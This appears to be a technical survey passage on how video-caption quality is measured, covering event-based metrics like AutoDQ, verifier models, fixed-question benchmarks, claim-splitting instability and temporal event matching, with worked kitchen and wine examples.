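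Asking the model to reason in writing does not solve the problem. In artificial clips of shuffled cups and flipped switches, where labels in the frames identified each event, it raised Qwen's success rate from 9% to 100% on pairs of videos that required opposite answers. In natural video, where the model had to find the event itself, written reasoning brought no significant improvement and lowered Qwen's accuracy on denials by 23.5 points. In most of the wrong answers that Weng and Huang analysed, the model concluded that the event had never happened. CuRe's verifier also writes an analysis before each verdict, so it may fail in the same way.

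When the verifier misses events, detailed captions suffer most, because each additional claim is another one it can wrongly reject. If it overlooked the cat sniffing the glass, Caption A's base precision would fall from 7/8 to 6/8 and its base score from 0.81 to 0.73, putting it behind B even without the calibration. The verifier is especially likely to miss brief events, because at two frames per second, a movement shorter than half a second can fall between frames.

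Averaging over many clips reduces the effect of a verifier's random mistakes, but not of mistakes that favour a particular model. Even random mistakes shrink the expected gap between models. If a verifier labelled true and false claims correctly 80% of the time, the expected gap in base precision between A and B would fall from 7.5 points to 4.5.

### Shared blind spots

Such a bias could arise when the captioning model and the verifier are related. Oguz and colleagues used a Qwen2.5-VL verifier to check captions from Qwen2.5-VL. It accepted 95.8% of the relations in the cooking captions, even though it had correctly labelled only 79.9% of the annotated test facts. They call this a "model–model consistency bias".

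In the same researchers' user study, people judged only 60.3% of such relations correct and marked a further 18.1% as involving something visible but irrelevant. Even if all of the latter counted as true, the total would be 78.4%, well below the verifier's figure. The gap suggests that accurate captions alone don't explain the high acceptance rate, and that the verifier is too lenient with captions from its own model family. The size of the gap is uncertain because the user study probably covered far fewer facts.

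Because the verifier's scores bunched near the top, they also correlated less closely with human judgements than scores based on the reference caption did. For single roles, the rank correlation was 0.28 for the verifier's scores and 0.43 for the caption-based scores. A verifier can therefore come closer to the true share of correct facts and still be worse at ranking captions.

CuRe has a similar arrangement. Its captioning model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct, is from the same family as the verifier. Before reinforcement learning, it was trained on 78,144 captions from Gemini 3.0 Pro, which also writes the references. If Gemini tends to leave out small background movements, the captioning model may learn to leave them out too, and comparing its captions with the reference will not reveal the omission. With a human-written reference, the training captions and the reference would no longer come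 from the same model. Using a verifier from another family would remove one source of shared error, although unrelated models may still miss the same movements.

Roy Dipta and colleagues provide further evidence that a model is a poor critic of itself. They had Qwen2.5-VL-7B revise its captions for up to ten rounds. Its score for describing events fell from 58.2 without feedback to 18.8 with feedback from a copy of itself that had no further training. With feedback from VC-Inspector, the same model after training on factual errors, the score was 58.6, only 0.4 points higher than without feedback.

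Imperfect verifiers can still be useful. Weng and Huang had a model write five answers to each question and used a verifier to choose one. The first answer was correct 44% of the time. Using Qwen as the verifier raised accuracy to about 53%, and using InternVL raised it to about 48%. A perfect verifier would have reached 72%, so Qwen achieved only about a third of the possible gain.

### The cost of verification

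Checking claims against a video takes more compute than comparing two paragraphs. A separate call to a large model for every claim would multiply that compute, but CuRe's prompt avoids this by submitting a list of claims together. Matching requires a call for each category, so a caption with claims in all ten categories would need at least twelve calls to the 235-billion-parameter model: one to split the text, one to verify the claims and ten to match them.

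Reinforcement learning repeats this for every sampled caption. With eight captions for each of 8,000 videos, CuRe had to score 64,000 captions. The training run took about 2,000 GPU-hours. Gao and colleagues describe the method as compute-intensive and say this limited how many verifiers and sources of references they could try. All their main results come from single training runs.

Smaller checkers need much less compute. The 3-billion-parameter version of VC-Inspector takes 0.30 seconds per clip on one A100 data-centre GPU, with 16 frames as input. However, it gives the whole caption one grade instead of judging each claim. Gao and colleagues suggest more specialised verifiers that need less compute as a next step.

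## The case for asking fixed questions of the caption

AutoDQ and CuRe both split the caption into parts and divide by the number of parts, so a caption's wording can affect its score. Fixed questions avoid this by leaving the caption whole. An evaluator prepares one list of questions about the video, then tests how many of them a language model can answer from each caption alone.

AutoDQ's event recall already works similarly, using one stored list of events per video. Fixed questions remove the need to extract a second list from the caption, so a caption loses no points for including a true detail that the annotator left out.

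In the kitchen example, suppose the evaluator turns the six reference events into questions such as "What does the woman take from the fridge?" Captions A and B each contain the answers to four of the six, so they tie, even though A is more complete. If the question writer instead watches the footage and asks about all ten events, A answers seven and B answers four. Both captions also falsely report that the woman drinks the milk, and neither list would reveal this error without an added question about whether she drinks it.

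### Right, wrong and not mentioned

A caption can fail a question by giving the wrong information or by giving none. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *What Is a Good Caption?*, keep the two apart. Their benchmark, CAPability, uses a judge model to decide whether a caption describes an annotated element correctly, describes it wrongly or does not mention it. With *r* elements right, *w* wrong and *o* not mentioned, the scores are:

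precision = r / (r + w)

recall = r / (r + w + o)

hit rate = (r + w) / (r + w + o)

Recall is therefore precision multiplied by the hit rate. On the eleven kitchen questions, A gets seven right and one wrong and leaves three unanswered. Its precision is 7/8 and its recall is 7/11. B's precision is 4/5 and its recall is 4/11, so A scores higher on both.

CAPability covers 12 aspects of a caption, from colour to camera movement, with nearly 11,000 images and videos. Its clips for actions and events come from DREAM-1K. For actions, Liu and colleagues checked captions against one item per clip rather than a full list. Three models each listed the actions in the clip, a fourth merged the lists and picked one item at random, and people checked whether it was correct. Over many clips, the share of chosen items that captions get right should approach the share for all items, but an action that all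 three models missed cannot be chosen. Two of the three, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were also among the models tested, which may have favoured them.

For events in CAPability, GPT-4o had a precision of 92.1% and a recall of 41.0%. On the DREAM-1K leaderboard, its recall was similar, at 35.7%, but its precision was 43.4%. AutoDQ, the metric DREAM-1K uses, counts every event in the caption when it measures precision. CAPability considers only the annotated event, so a caption could include five other, invented events and still count as correct.

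The line between "wrong" and "not mentioned" also matters. GPT-4o's captions addressed the chosen action in 93.4% of clips but were right in only 54.9% of those. When the annotated element is an object's category, a caption that mentions any object counts as addressing it. If the same rule applies to actions, a caption that correctly reports a different action counts as wrong, so captions can be penalized for accurate detail.

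Fixed annotations also let an evaluator ask a model the same questions while it watches the video. GPT-4o answered 78.6% of the event questions correctly this way, but its captions had omitted or misreported the event in 51.7% of those cases. Many omissions are therefore not simply failures of perception, although a direct question also gives the model a cue about where to look.

The judging was stable too. Liu and colleagues scored the same Gemini 1.5 Pro captions five times, and the gap between the highest and lowest result averaged 1.1 percentage points for precision and 1.0 for recall.

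### Yes-or-no questions in VCapsBench

*VCapsBench* (2025) uses the same three outcomes with 109,796 yes-or-no questions about 5,677 videos, or about 19 per video. The questions fall into 21 categories, including actions, lighting and camera movement. A language model reads the caption and answers "yes", "no" or "unanswerable". It answers each question three times, and the evaluators use the consensus.

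The names of the scores differ from CAPability's. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly, which CAPability calls recall. Coverage is the hit rate. The inconsistency rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the caption addresses, or one minus precision. A selection of the results, in per cent:

| Model | Accuracy | Coverage | Inconsistency rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 73.9 | 86.5 | 14.6 |
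| GPT-4o | 63.1 | 75.0 | 15.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 61.2 | 72.9 | 16.0 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 53.3 | 68.0 | 21.6 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 45.1 | 54.7 | 17.5 |

These models differ much more in coverage than in how often they are wrong about what they cover. Coverage generally rose with caption length, so part of the difference in coverage may reflect how much each model writes.

Gemini's lead may be overstated. *VCapsBench* acknowledges that Gemini's captions helped to produce the questions, which may have raised its coverage. A Gemini model also filtered the questions, and another appears to have answered them for the scores above. But Gemini models also led in all the content and colour categories when GPT-4.1 gave the answers.

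### Key points in longer videos

An evaluator can use statements instead of questions. For *CapRiCorn-1K*, three annotators each marked about 40 key points per video. Two senior annotators selected from these, and a lead expert merged their selections. The final lists average about 36 points, and the videos average just over four minutes. Human annotators chose the points, so the list does not depend on what a model detected.

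The judge gives each key point one of three marks: correct, partly correct or containing errors, or not mentioned. Accuracy is the share of key points marked correct, and coverage also includes those with the second mark. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 42.5% for accuracy and 53.3% for coverage, compared with 28.8% and 41.9% for AVoCaDO, a much smaller open model. Both scores divide by the total number of key points, so neither measures precision, and a false statement unrelated to any key point doesn't change either score.

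The benchmark also tests whether a caption makes clear that the same person appears in different scenes. The judge collects the caption's descriptions of that person and groups those that a reader would think refer to the same person. The score is the number of pairs within the groups divided by the number of possible pairs among that person's key points. If a woman has four key points and the caption seems to attribute the last to someone else, three of the six pairs remain and the score is 0.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 39.1% and AVoCaDO 18.4%. AutoDQ has no equivalent measure.

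There is some evidence that key-point scores reflect how useful a caption is. When GPT-4.1 answered questions about long videos using only captions from different models, its results correlated at 0.925 with the captions' overall quality on *CapRiCorn-1K*.

### CapRL++ uses the answers as a reward

Yang and colleagues train captioning models with multiple-choice questions. In their method, CapRL++, a vision-language model writes a caption without access to the questions. A language model then answers the questions from the caption alone, and its accuracy is the main part of the reward. The rest of the reward favors well-formed timestamps in chronological order and limits length.

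Language models tend to favour certain answer positions, so CapRL++ draws a question eight times for each caption and shuffles the options every time. The average score on three video tests was 45.7 with eight draws and 43.9 with one.

Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B and Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions. Some are about visible details, such as what a woman holds in her left hand, and others are about when something happens. To remove questions answerable by common sense, Yang and colleagues kept only those that a filtering model answered correctly with the video and incorrectly without it. About 20,000 video question–answer pairs remained.

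A few questions per video were enough for training. In one experiment, training with one question per video raised the average score from 39.7 to 45.2, while four or eight questions raised it to 46.5. Because the captioning model cannot predict which detail a question will concern, training favors captions that describe the whole video. An incomplete list of questions is therefore a smaller problem in training than in a benchmark, where the list directly determines a caption's score.

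Yang and colleagues tested the trained model by having a language model answer benchmark questions from its captions. The average score rose from 41.2 for the original Qwen3-VL-4B to 47.5, slightly above the 46.0 of Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B. Training the 4B model on grades from a judge model instead gave 44.7. The test closely resembles the training reward, so a gain was to be expected.

A more independent test used the captions to train another vision-language model, Molmo2-4B. The model averaged 40.6 on eight video benchmarks when trained on captions from Tarsier2-7B and 45.9 when trained on captions from CapRL++. Most of the difference came from three benchmarks that require locating events in time, where the average rose from 13.0 to 25.9. On the other five, it rose only from 57.2 to 57.9. The CapRL++ captions include timestamps, which probably explains much of the gain.

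### MVRCap and the links between events

AutoDQ judges each event separately, so it can miss errors where a caption reverses the order of events or swaps cause and effect. *Towards Comprehensive Video Captioning via Hierarchical Multi-Dimensional Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes this objection to rewards that treat a caption as an unordered set of facts. Its training method, MVRCap, instead uses questions, which can cover order and causes directly.

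MVRCap has about 205,000 questions on 5,000 videos, or 41 per video. They cover entities, actions, time, camera, setting and style. Each subject has questions about explicit facts, such as whether a person is present or which event came first, and a second level about finer details and explanations, such as how an action changed its surroundings. GPT-5 checked the questions and answers against the videos, and people reviewed samples.

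The reward has three parts with equal weights:

- For coverage, a text-only judge tests whether the caption contains enough information to answer each question. MVRCap calculates accuracy within each subject and averages the six results, so a subject with many questions does not dominate.
- For factuality, the judge compares the caption with a reference description, apparently also written by a model, and lowers the score for invented objects, contradicted actions and events in the wrong order.
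- A conciseness term penalises captions that exceed a length limit.

An experiment that removed one part of the reward at a time suggests that the questions and the factuality check contribute similar amounts to accuracy. On VDC, a benchmark for detailed video captions, accuracy was 49.7% with the full reward, 47.1% without the questions, and 47.9% without the factuality check.

None of these experiments tests the questions about causes and order separately, so they show that the combined reward works, but not that links between events are the reason. Splitting a text into claims does not necessarily remove those links, since "The glass breaks because the man drops it" can be one claim if the decomposition prompt allows it. A fixed question list also misses any link that its writer did not ask about.

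### What a fixed list can miss

The strongest reply from researchers who split captions is that a question tests only what its writer thought to ask. Gao and colleagues check every claim in the caption, so CuRe can catch the mistaken claim that the woman drinks the milk even if nobody anticipated it. MVRCap's factuality check would probably miss this mistake because it looks for contradictions, and the kitchen reference contains nothing about whether she drinks the milk.

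Results for CapRL++ are consistent with this concern. Yang and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash write denser references for DREAM-1K and relaxed the matching to accept plausible extra details. Against these references, CapRL++ training raised Qwen3-VL-4B's recall from 33.4% to 45.4% but lowered its precision from 89.4% to 82.3%. F1 still rose from 48.6% to 58.5%. Yang and colleagues attribute the lower precision partly to occasional hallucinations and partly to true details that even the new references leave out. Measuring how much each contributes would require checking the rejected statements against the videos.

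Automatic question writing can also narrow the range of questions. *VCapsBench* removed question–answer pairs that appeared only once among the outputs of several models, because they were likely to be invalid. This filters out mistakes, but it can also remove questions about a brief movement that appeared in only one model's output.

The answering model may also guess. For example, one question in *VCapsBench* is whether a stop sign is octagonal. A caption that mentions a stop sign without describing its shape doesn't answer this, but the model could still answer "yes" from general knowledge of stop signs. The "unanswerable" option helps only if the model doesn't use that knowledge. Most of the correct answers are "yes", so a tendency to answer "yes" would also raise scores.

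CapRL++ removes questions that the filtering model can answer without the video, but a partial caption can still make an answer easy to guess. For example, "What does the woman take from the fridge?" is hard to answer with no context. If the caption mentions only that she pours milk into a glass, "milk" becomes the obvious guess, and the caption gets credit for an event it omitted.

### Comparisons with event-based rewards

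*VideoCap-R1* (2025) uses an event-based reward, with an event score that follows AutoDQ. The reward is 0 if event recall is below a lower threshold, 0.5 if it is between the lower and upper thresholds, and 1 if it is above the upper one. MVRCap's developers call this reward coarse-grained. Two captions that cover different numbers of events can get the same reward, and if all the captions in a GRPO group get the same reward, the model learns nothing from it.

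In MVRCap's results on VDC, VideoCap-R1 scored 43.0%, Qwen2.5-VL-7B without further training scored 43.5%, and the same model trained with MVRCap scored 49.7%. These scores don't show that questions make a better reward than events, because MVRCap also used different training videos and first fine-tuned its model on 4,000 captions from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reinforcement learning without that fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 43.5% to 44.3%.

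The comparison between CapRL++ and Tarsier2, which was trained on pairs chosen with AutoDQ, is no better controlled. Tarsier2 is an older model with a different base. It scored 37.8 on the caption-based question test, while Qwen3-VL-4B scored 41.2 before any CapRL++ training. Yang and colleagues made their comparison on the same base model, but they used a judge's overall grades instead of an event score. Neither they nor MVRCap's developers report training one base model on the same videos, once with questions and once with event scores.

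## Does splitting text into events give a stable count?

Every event score is a fraction whose denominator is the number of events a language model splits the text into. The same caption can therefore receive different scores depending on how the model divides it.

Suppose a caption reads, "A man opens a bottle of wine, lifts it and pours a glass, then hands the glass to a waiter." In the video, the man opens the bottle, lifts it and pours, but he keeps the glass. One model might extract two events from the caption, "The man pours wine" and "The man hands the glass to a waiter", for a precision of 1/2. Another might list the opening, the lifting and the pouring separately, for a precision of 3/4, even though the caption and the video are the same. Dividing the false part more finely lowers precision. If a model listed "The man holds out the glass" and "The waiter takes the glass" alongside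 a single pouring event, precision would fall to 1/3.

While training Tarsier2, Yuan and colleagues found that linking each event to particular frames in their annotations for 150,000 clips often broke complete events into steps, such as opening a bottle, lifting it and pouring. They later fine-tuned the model on more natural descriptions. They were trying to improve Tarsier2's style, not test AutoDQ, but their example shows that one action can easily be split into three events.

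Dividing the reference into events differently can even reverse the ranking of two captions. Suppose a man pours wine, makes a toast and drinks. Caption C covers the toast and the drinking, while caption D covers only the pouring but describes each of its three steps. If the reference lists three events, C's recall is 2/3 and D's is 1/3. If it lists the three pouring steps separately, making five events, C's recall is 2/5 and D's is 3/5.

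Finer splitting does not change the ratios if it is even, for example if every event becomes three pieces with the same verdict as the original. Random unevenness should largely average out over a thousand clips. Differences in captioning models' writing habits will remain, because a model that spells out each step may produce more events per action than one that writes compactly.

### What makes the count vary

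Events are supposed to be indivisible, but actions have no obvious smallest part. Even lifting a bottle involves gripping it. *LF-VideoQA* (2026), a benchmark for understanding long videos, includes rules for extracting events from film scripts. The model must group consecutive lines about one ongoing action and split a line that describes distinct actions, so "A enters and shoots B" yields two events. The rules don't specify whether opening a bottle, lifting it and pouring from it are one ongoing action or three distinct ones.

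AutoDQ's prompt asks for "key" events, which leaves the model to decide what is important. People don't fully agree on this either. For *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), three annotators judged 270 events that a language model had extracted from stories, mixed with 138 other passages from the same stories. A majority accepted 91.9% of the extracted events as main events, but all three agreed on only 175 of the 270. A majority also accepted 28.6% of the 77 passages describing minor actions or changes, which the model had left out. Agreeing on key events may be even harder for short video clips, which often lack a plot that would show which actions matter.

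The ten-event limit probably has little effect on DREAM-1K's references, which average 6.3 events, but it can distort the scores of long captions. Suppose a caption contains 15 events and the reference supports 12 of them, so its full precision is 80%. If the model leaves out five supported events, the measured precision falls to 70%, but if it leaves out the three unsupported events and two others, it rises to 100%. The judge reads the whole caption when scoring recall, so all 15 events can earn credit there, while at most ten can count against the caption in precision.

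Longer videos make the problem worse. *FIOVA* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2024) used the same ten-event prompt on videos averaging 33.6 seconds, almost four times the average length of a DREAM-1K clip. Each of its references merges descriptions by five people, so some probably contain more than ten events.

Repeated events give one action extra weight. The prompt forbids them, but a model can still list both "The man picks up a cup" and "The man picks up a cup from the table". If both are correct, the caption gets credit twice for one action, and if both are wrong, it loses credit twice.

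Replacing pronouns with nouns can remove context or fail to supply it. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors checked 410 claims that a language model had extracted from 15 written answers. One claim misstated the answer, and 13 (3.2%) needed the surrounding text to make sense. Video captions may be more prone to this problem because AutoDQ also drops details of appearance. If a clip shows two men, both may appear in the event list as "the man", and a caption that attributes one man's action to the other could then receive credit.

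Finally, the model may invent or drop events. An invented event can make an accurate caption look wrong, and dropping a false event hides a hallucination. The model can also correct an error by accident. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) gives the example of a text with the wrong birth date for the actor Lanny Flaherty. If the model writes the right date in its list, the text passes the check despite the error.

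### Evidence from written text

Wanner and colleagues measured how much the splitting method matters. They took biographies of 500 people written by each of 12 language models, split the texts in six ways and calculated FActScore, the percentage of claims that Wikipedia supports. They also counted how many extracted claims the original sentences supported. The table shows averages over the 12 models.

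| Splitting method | Claims per biography | Claims supported by the original sentence (%) | FActScore (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with examples split into the smallest possible units | 43.5 | 96.0 | 33.0 |
| Grammatical parser, with a language model rewording the output | 33.2 | 86.0 | 24.1 |
| Prompt asking the model to split "as much as possible" | 32.9 | 97.2 | 34.9 |
| Original FActScore prompt | 32.6 | 97.2 | 35.3 |
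| Prompt that includes a grammatical parse | 28.1 | 93.9 | 33.8 |
| Prompt with coarser examples | 20.2 | 98.1 | 33.0 |

The finest method produced more than twice as many claims as the coarsest. Both gave an average score of 33.0, but scores for individual models changed in opposite directions. Moving from the coarsest to the finest method lowered GPT-4's score from 54.8 to 51.1 and raised that of Alpaca 13B, a small open model, from 35.1 to 38.9. The gap between them shrank from 19.7 points to 12.2. Part of the change may come from FActScore's length penalty, since coarse splitting makes short texts look even shorter.

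The parser distorted the results most. It turned a mention of "civil rights" into the claim "Rights are civil", which is unlikely to appear in Wikipedia. GPT-4 ranked first with every other method, but below ChatGPT and Alpaca 65B with the parser. A poor splitter can therefore change the ranking of models as well as lower their scores.

The examples in the prompt seemed to matter more than the instruction. The original FActScore prompt and the prompt that asked for as much splitting as possible used the same examples and produced almost the same number of claims. Replacing the examples with more finely divided ones raised the count by about ten. Two labs that give a model the same instruction but different examples could therefore get quite different lists.

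Wanner and colleagues introduced DecompScore to compare splitting methods. It is the average number of claims per text that the original sentences support. The finest method scored 42.3 and the coarsest 20.0. A high score requires many claims and few invented ones, but Huang points out that a model could also get one by paraphrasing the same true claim repeatedly. DecompScore also rewards finer splitting, which is reasonable for locating an error in a biography, but for video it would favour splitting the wine pouring into three.

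Huang replaces the single count with three measures. Completeness is the estimated probability that the extracted claims together support the original text. Correctness is the share of claims that the original supports. Semantic entropy measures variety by placing claims in the same cluster if one entails the other:

semantic entropy = −Σ P(C) log P(C)

where P(C) is the share of claims in cluster C. With natural logarithms, four distinct claims score 1.39. If two of the four are paraphrases, the score falls to 1.04.

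Entropy, correctness and completeness have to be read together, because a model can get high entropy by producing many unrelated claims. In Huang's tests, Llama-3.2-3B had the highest entropy, at 2.62, but only 10.8% correctness and 24.4% completeness. Qwen3-32B reached 94.8% correctness and 95.7% completeness. A model with 0.78 billion parameters, which Huang trained using all three measures as a reward, reached 99.0% and 93.7%.

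These figures probably overstate how well the stronger models would split a detailed caption, because Huang's test texts contain only about 1.5 claims on average. The models that calculate the measures were also trained on examples split by Qwen3-32B, which may favour Qwen. Good scores on the measures didn't make the lists more useful for fact-checking. All seven fact-checking systems Huang tested were less accurate with the trained splitter than with the undivided text, by 0.1 to 6.6 percentage points. However, those tests rejected a text if any of its claims failed, whereas event precision would deduct only a fraction.

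Agreement with human lists is also limited. In *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) had annotators split 500 Chinese answers into 4,956 claims, then compared these with lists from seven language models. With three examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo had an F1 of 11.1% for exact matches and 36.1% when similar wording also counted. The best of the seven reached 20.6% and 44.3%, and fine-tuning on the human lists raised this to 41.1% and 65.7%. Some mismatches must be harmless differences in wording, and all the models date from 2024 or earlier. Still, AutoDQ uses the GPT-3.5 Turbo family for extraction, and in this test GPT-3.5 Turbo often divided text differently from people who followed written definitions.

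### How far this applies to video

The same mechanism affects video captions, but the size of the effect may differ. AutoDQ leaves out static facts, so it doesn't matter whether "French mathematician" is one claim or two, but the event count still depends on where one action is split from the next. Its lists are also shorter, so one extra event changes precision more. Adding a supported event raises precision from 50% to 60% when two of four events were supported, but only to 51.2% when 20 of 40 were.

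A limited literature search found no study that split the same video captions several times, or with several models, and compared the event counts. Such a test would take little compute because it needs only text. An evaluator could split a few hundred captions ten times with each of several models, keep the judge fixed, and report how much the precision scores and rankings change.

The closest experiments repeat the judging but don't split the captions into events. In *GLaVE-Cap* (2025), GPT-4o answered fixed questions from captions three times, and the overall scores barely changed. Individual answers changed most often when the caption only implied the information, with GPT-4o switching between an answer and "not mentioned". In *CAPability* (2025), GPT-4-Turbo, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-Max ranked seven captioning models in the same order. These results are good evidence that judging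 against a fixed list can be stable, but they are little evidence that AutoDQ's precision is stable, because it depends on a new list of events for every caption.

### Ways to make the count more stable

The simplest improvement is to remove invented events before scoring. Wanner and colleagues recommend discarding any extracted claim that the original text does not support. With their finest-grained method, this removed only 1.2 of 43.5 claims per biography, so filtering may not shorten the lists much. It cannot restore events that the splitter dropped. It also does not fix differences in granularity, since opening, lifting and pouring are all in the caption and would all pass the filter.

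A fixed, human-checked list of reference events applies the same granularity to every caption's recall, although captions C and D show that the choice of granularity still matters. Precision remains a problem because no one can list a caption's events before the model writes it. *video-SALMONN 2* partly avoids this by dividing the number of hallucinated events by the number of events in the reference list. That keeps the denominator constant, but the numerator still depends on how many hallucinations the judge counts. With a ten-event reference, the false claim about the waiter would give a hallucination rate of 10% if the judge counted it as one event and 20% if it counted it as two.

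Another option is to count captions instead of events. *NOAH* (2025), a benchmark for hallucination and omission in video captions, reports the share of captions with at least one hallucinated event. The wine caption counts as one faulty caption however finely a model splits it. But a caption with one error counts the same as a caption with ten, and a longer caption has more chances to contain an error. *NOAH* therefore also reports rates per event, which again depend on how the model splits the caption.

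Typed categories, as in CuRe, stop a long list of colours from outweighing the actions, but they don't determine how many events to count in one action. That count can matter more with the one-to-one matching that Gao and colleagues use. If the reference has separate claims for opening, lifting and pouring, one caption claim that combines all three can match only one, so recall is 1/3.

Weighting events by importance could solve the problem for recall. Hu and colleagues assign each reference event a weight based on human judgements, and the weights for a video add up to one. If pouring has a weight of 0.4, its three steps could share that 0.4, and splitting it would not change the recall of a caption that covers or omits the whole action. But if people rate each step as highly as they would have rated the whole action, pouring will count for more after the split. The weights also apply only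 to reference events, so they don't determine how a model should divide the caption.

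## Can a judge model recognise the same event in other words?

Even with fixed event lists, the judge model has to recognise an event when the other text describes it in different words. If a woman shuts a window in the reference and closes it in the caption, each sentence entails the other, so the event should count towards both recall and precision. Harder cases depend on how strictly the judge applies entailment, and the prompts give little guidance. The prompt that Hu and colleagues print defines "entailment" only as the description entailing the event.

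Synonyms complicate scoring even when the output is a single verb. *VidEvent* (2025), a dataset of events in videos, can't always separate "chat" from "talk", so it counts a prediction as correct if any of a model's top five verbs matches the annotation. Language models handle synonyms better, but not perfectly. In *Video Action Differencing* (2025), a language model matches short descriptions of how two performances of an action differ. It had trouble matching equivalent descriptions that used different words, so the researchers told it to match visually similar ones "even if the word choices differ".

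### More and less specific wording

Statements that differ only in synonyms entail each other, but a specific statement entails a general one and not the reverse. "The man sprints" entails "the man runs", because anyone who sprints is running. "The man runs" doesn't entail "the man sprints", because he may be jogging.

Suppose two captions differ from a reference only in how specific they are:

| Reference | Caption E | Caption F |
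|---|---|---|
| A man runs across a roof | A man sprints across a roof | A man moves across a roof |
| He picks up a gun | He picks up a revolver | He picks up an object |
| He opens a door | He opens a door | He opens a door |
| He shouts | He shouts | He shouts |

Caption E supports all four reference events, so its recall is 100%. The reference supports only two of E's four events, because it mentions neither sprinting nor a revolver, so E's precision is 50%. Caption F has 50% recall and 100% precision. Both captions have an F1 of 66.7%, even if the man did sprint and pick up a revolver, which would make E more informative. A score that gave precision more weight than recall would rank F, the vague caption, above E.

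In *OmniCapBench* (2026), a benchmark for describing pictures and sound, vague descriptions can score high on precision but low on recall. One reference describes the continuous buzzing of a hedge trimmer, the sound of it cutting through bushes and faint outdoor sounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned only the buzzing and cutting, and received 5 for precision but 3 for recall. Across the benchmark, the small open model MiniCPM-o-2.6 had the highest precision for scene descriptions, at 76.3, but its recall was only 20.4.

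A lenient judge penalises a caption less for wording that is more specific than the annotation. The prompt in *NOAH* treats an event as hallucinated only if the annotated events cannot "reasonably" support it, so "sprints" might pass against "runs". But the same leniency would also excuse a caption that says a man sprints when he is only jogging. Other benchmarks are deliberately strict about vague wording. *When Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026), which tests whether models can detect misinformation in videos, gives no credit for saying only that a video is misleading, because the answer must identify the specific manipulation.

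### Different names, and results instead of actions

Two texts may also refer to the same person differently. *NEST* (2026), a benchmark about events in long videos, gives the example of "the detective" and "Officer Miller". A judge model can accept this pair as a match, while an exact word comparison would reject it. But if neither text connects the name with the job, the model's verdict is a guess.

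A film clip in *AVSCap* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of audiovisual captions, combines this problem with the previous one. In the reference, Steve Rogers sprints across a rooftop. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's caption, a man in a grey shirt runs towards a helicopter. Under strict entailment, the caption doesn't support the reference event, because neither the name nor the sprinting follows from it. A person who had seen the clip might still decide that both describe the same moment.

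The same clip could also produce a false match once AutoDQ drops details of appearance. The reference describes a man in a dark suit bursting through a metal door with a handgun, but another model's caption describes him as a blond man in a grey T-shirt.

Some captions describe an action by its result. "The vase lies in pieces on the floor" suggests that the vase broke, but not that it broke during the clip or that the cat knocked it over. *Facial Dynamics in Video* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a study of captions for facial expressions, contains a real example. In the annotation, a young man's eyes are wide open at the start, while in the caption they widen. His eyes may have been wide open all along, so the annotation doesn't support the caption.

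A judge may fill such gaps from general knowledge. If a man pours wine and raises the glass, the judge might accept that he drinks, because people usually do. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) examined a related problem in question answering, where judges can rely on their own knowledge instead of the reference answer. The thirteen judge models it tested had different error rates on the same decisions.

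### Whole texts and matched pairs

Checking an event against the whole text, as AutoDQ does, helps when no single sentence contains the event. Suppose a reference event is "The man moves the chair to the window", and the caption says that he lifts the chair, carries it across the room and puts it down by the window. The three actions together support the event, but a judge that compared each action with the event separately might reject all three.

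However, it allows one broad statement to earn credit several times. A lenient judge might accept "The woman makes breakfast" as support for cracking an egg, toasting bread and pouring juice, giving the caption a recall of 3/3. One-to-one matching would limit it to 1/3, just as it would limit the accurate claim about the wine.

*OmniCapBench* searches for matches in both directions, partly because a model may divide an action into three segments where the annotation has one. It first aligns shots by time and then compares the descriptions within them, so similar actions at different points in the video are less likely to match. AutoDQ cannot do this because it has no timestamps.

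Comparing events in pairs also requires more decisions. With eight caption events and six reference events, AutoDQ makes 14 decisions, while comparing every pair takes 48. If a judge wrongly accepts 2% of unrelated pairs and its errors are independent, an unsupported caption event has an 11% chance of being wrongly matched to at least one of the six reference events.

### Temporal Event Matching

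Whole-text entailment and one-to-one matching do not necessarily check the order of events. Zhao and colleagues developed Temporal Event Matching (TEM) to check it as well. ChatGPT first extracts events from both texts, much as in AutoDQ, then labels every pair of events as having the same meaning, opposite meanings or no relation. "Same meaning" only requires similar facial actions or emotions, so it is looser than entailment, and it applies equally in both directions. In their example, ChatGPT matches "Eyes open at the beginning" with "Eyes wide open".

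The next step finds the longest common subsequence, the longest series of matching events that occurs in the same order in both texts. Other events may come in between. If this series has *L* events and the caption has *m*, then:

TEM = (L/m + F1) / 2

For example, suppose the reference describes a man who opens a box, takes out a ring, kneels and smiles. If the caption has him kneel before he takes out the ring, every event still has a match, so F1 is 1. The longest series of events in the right order has three events, such as opening the box, kneeling and smiling, so the order score is 3/4 and TEM is 0.875. The table compares this with other captions of the same clip.

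| Caption | F1 | Order score | TEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four events in order | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Middle two swapped | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| All four in reverse order | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| Only the first event | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

The last row shows a weakness in the order score. A caption with one correct event gets full marks because the score divides by the number of caption events, so it scores higher than a caption that includes all four events in reverse. Dividing by the number of reference events would remove this advantage, but the score would then penalise omissions as well as mistakes in order.

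TEM also assumes that a caption mentions events in the order they happen in the video. "He smiles after he kneels" gives the right order but mentions the smile first, so it loses credit if the extracted list keeps the order of mention. Simultaneous events have no correct order, and facial expressions contain many of them, such as eyes widening as a mouth opens.

In Zhao and colleagues' results, TEM and AutoDQ mostly ranked models the same way. One exception was PLLaVA, which scored 0.393 on AutoDQ against VideoLLaMA2's 0.344, while their TEM scores were almost identical, at 0.257 and 0.258. Unmatched caption events also lower the order score, so this doesn't necessarily mean that VideoLLaMA2 was better at ordering events. Zhao and colleagues don't compare TEM with human judgements of order.

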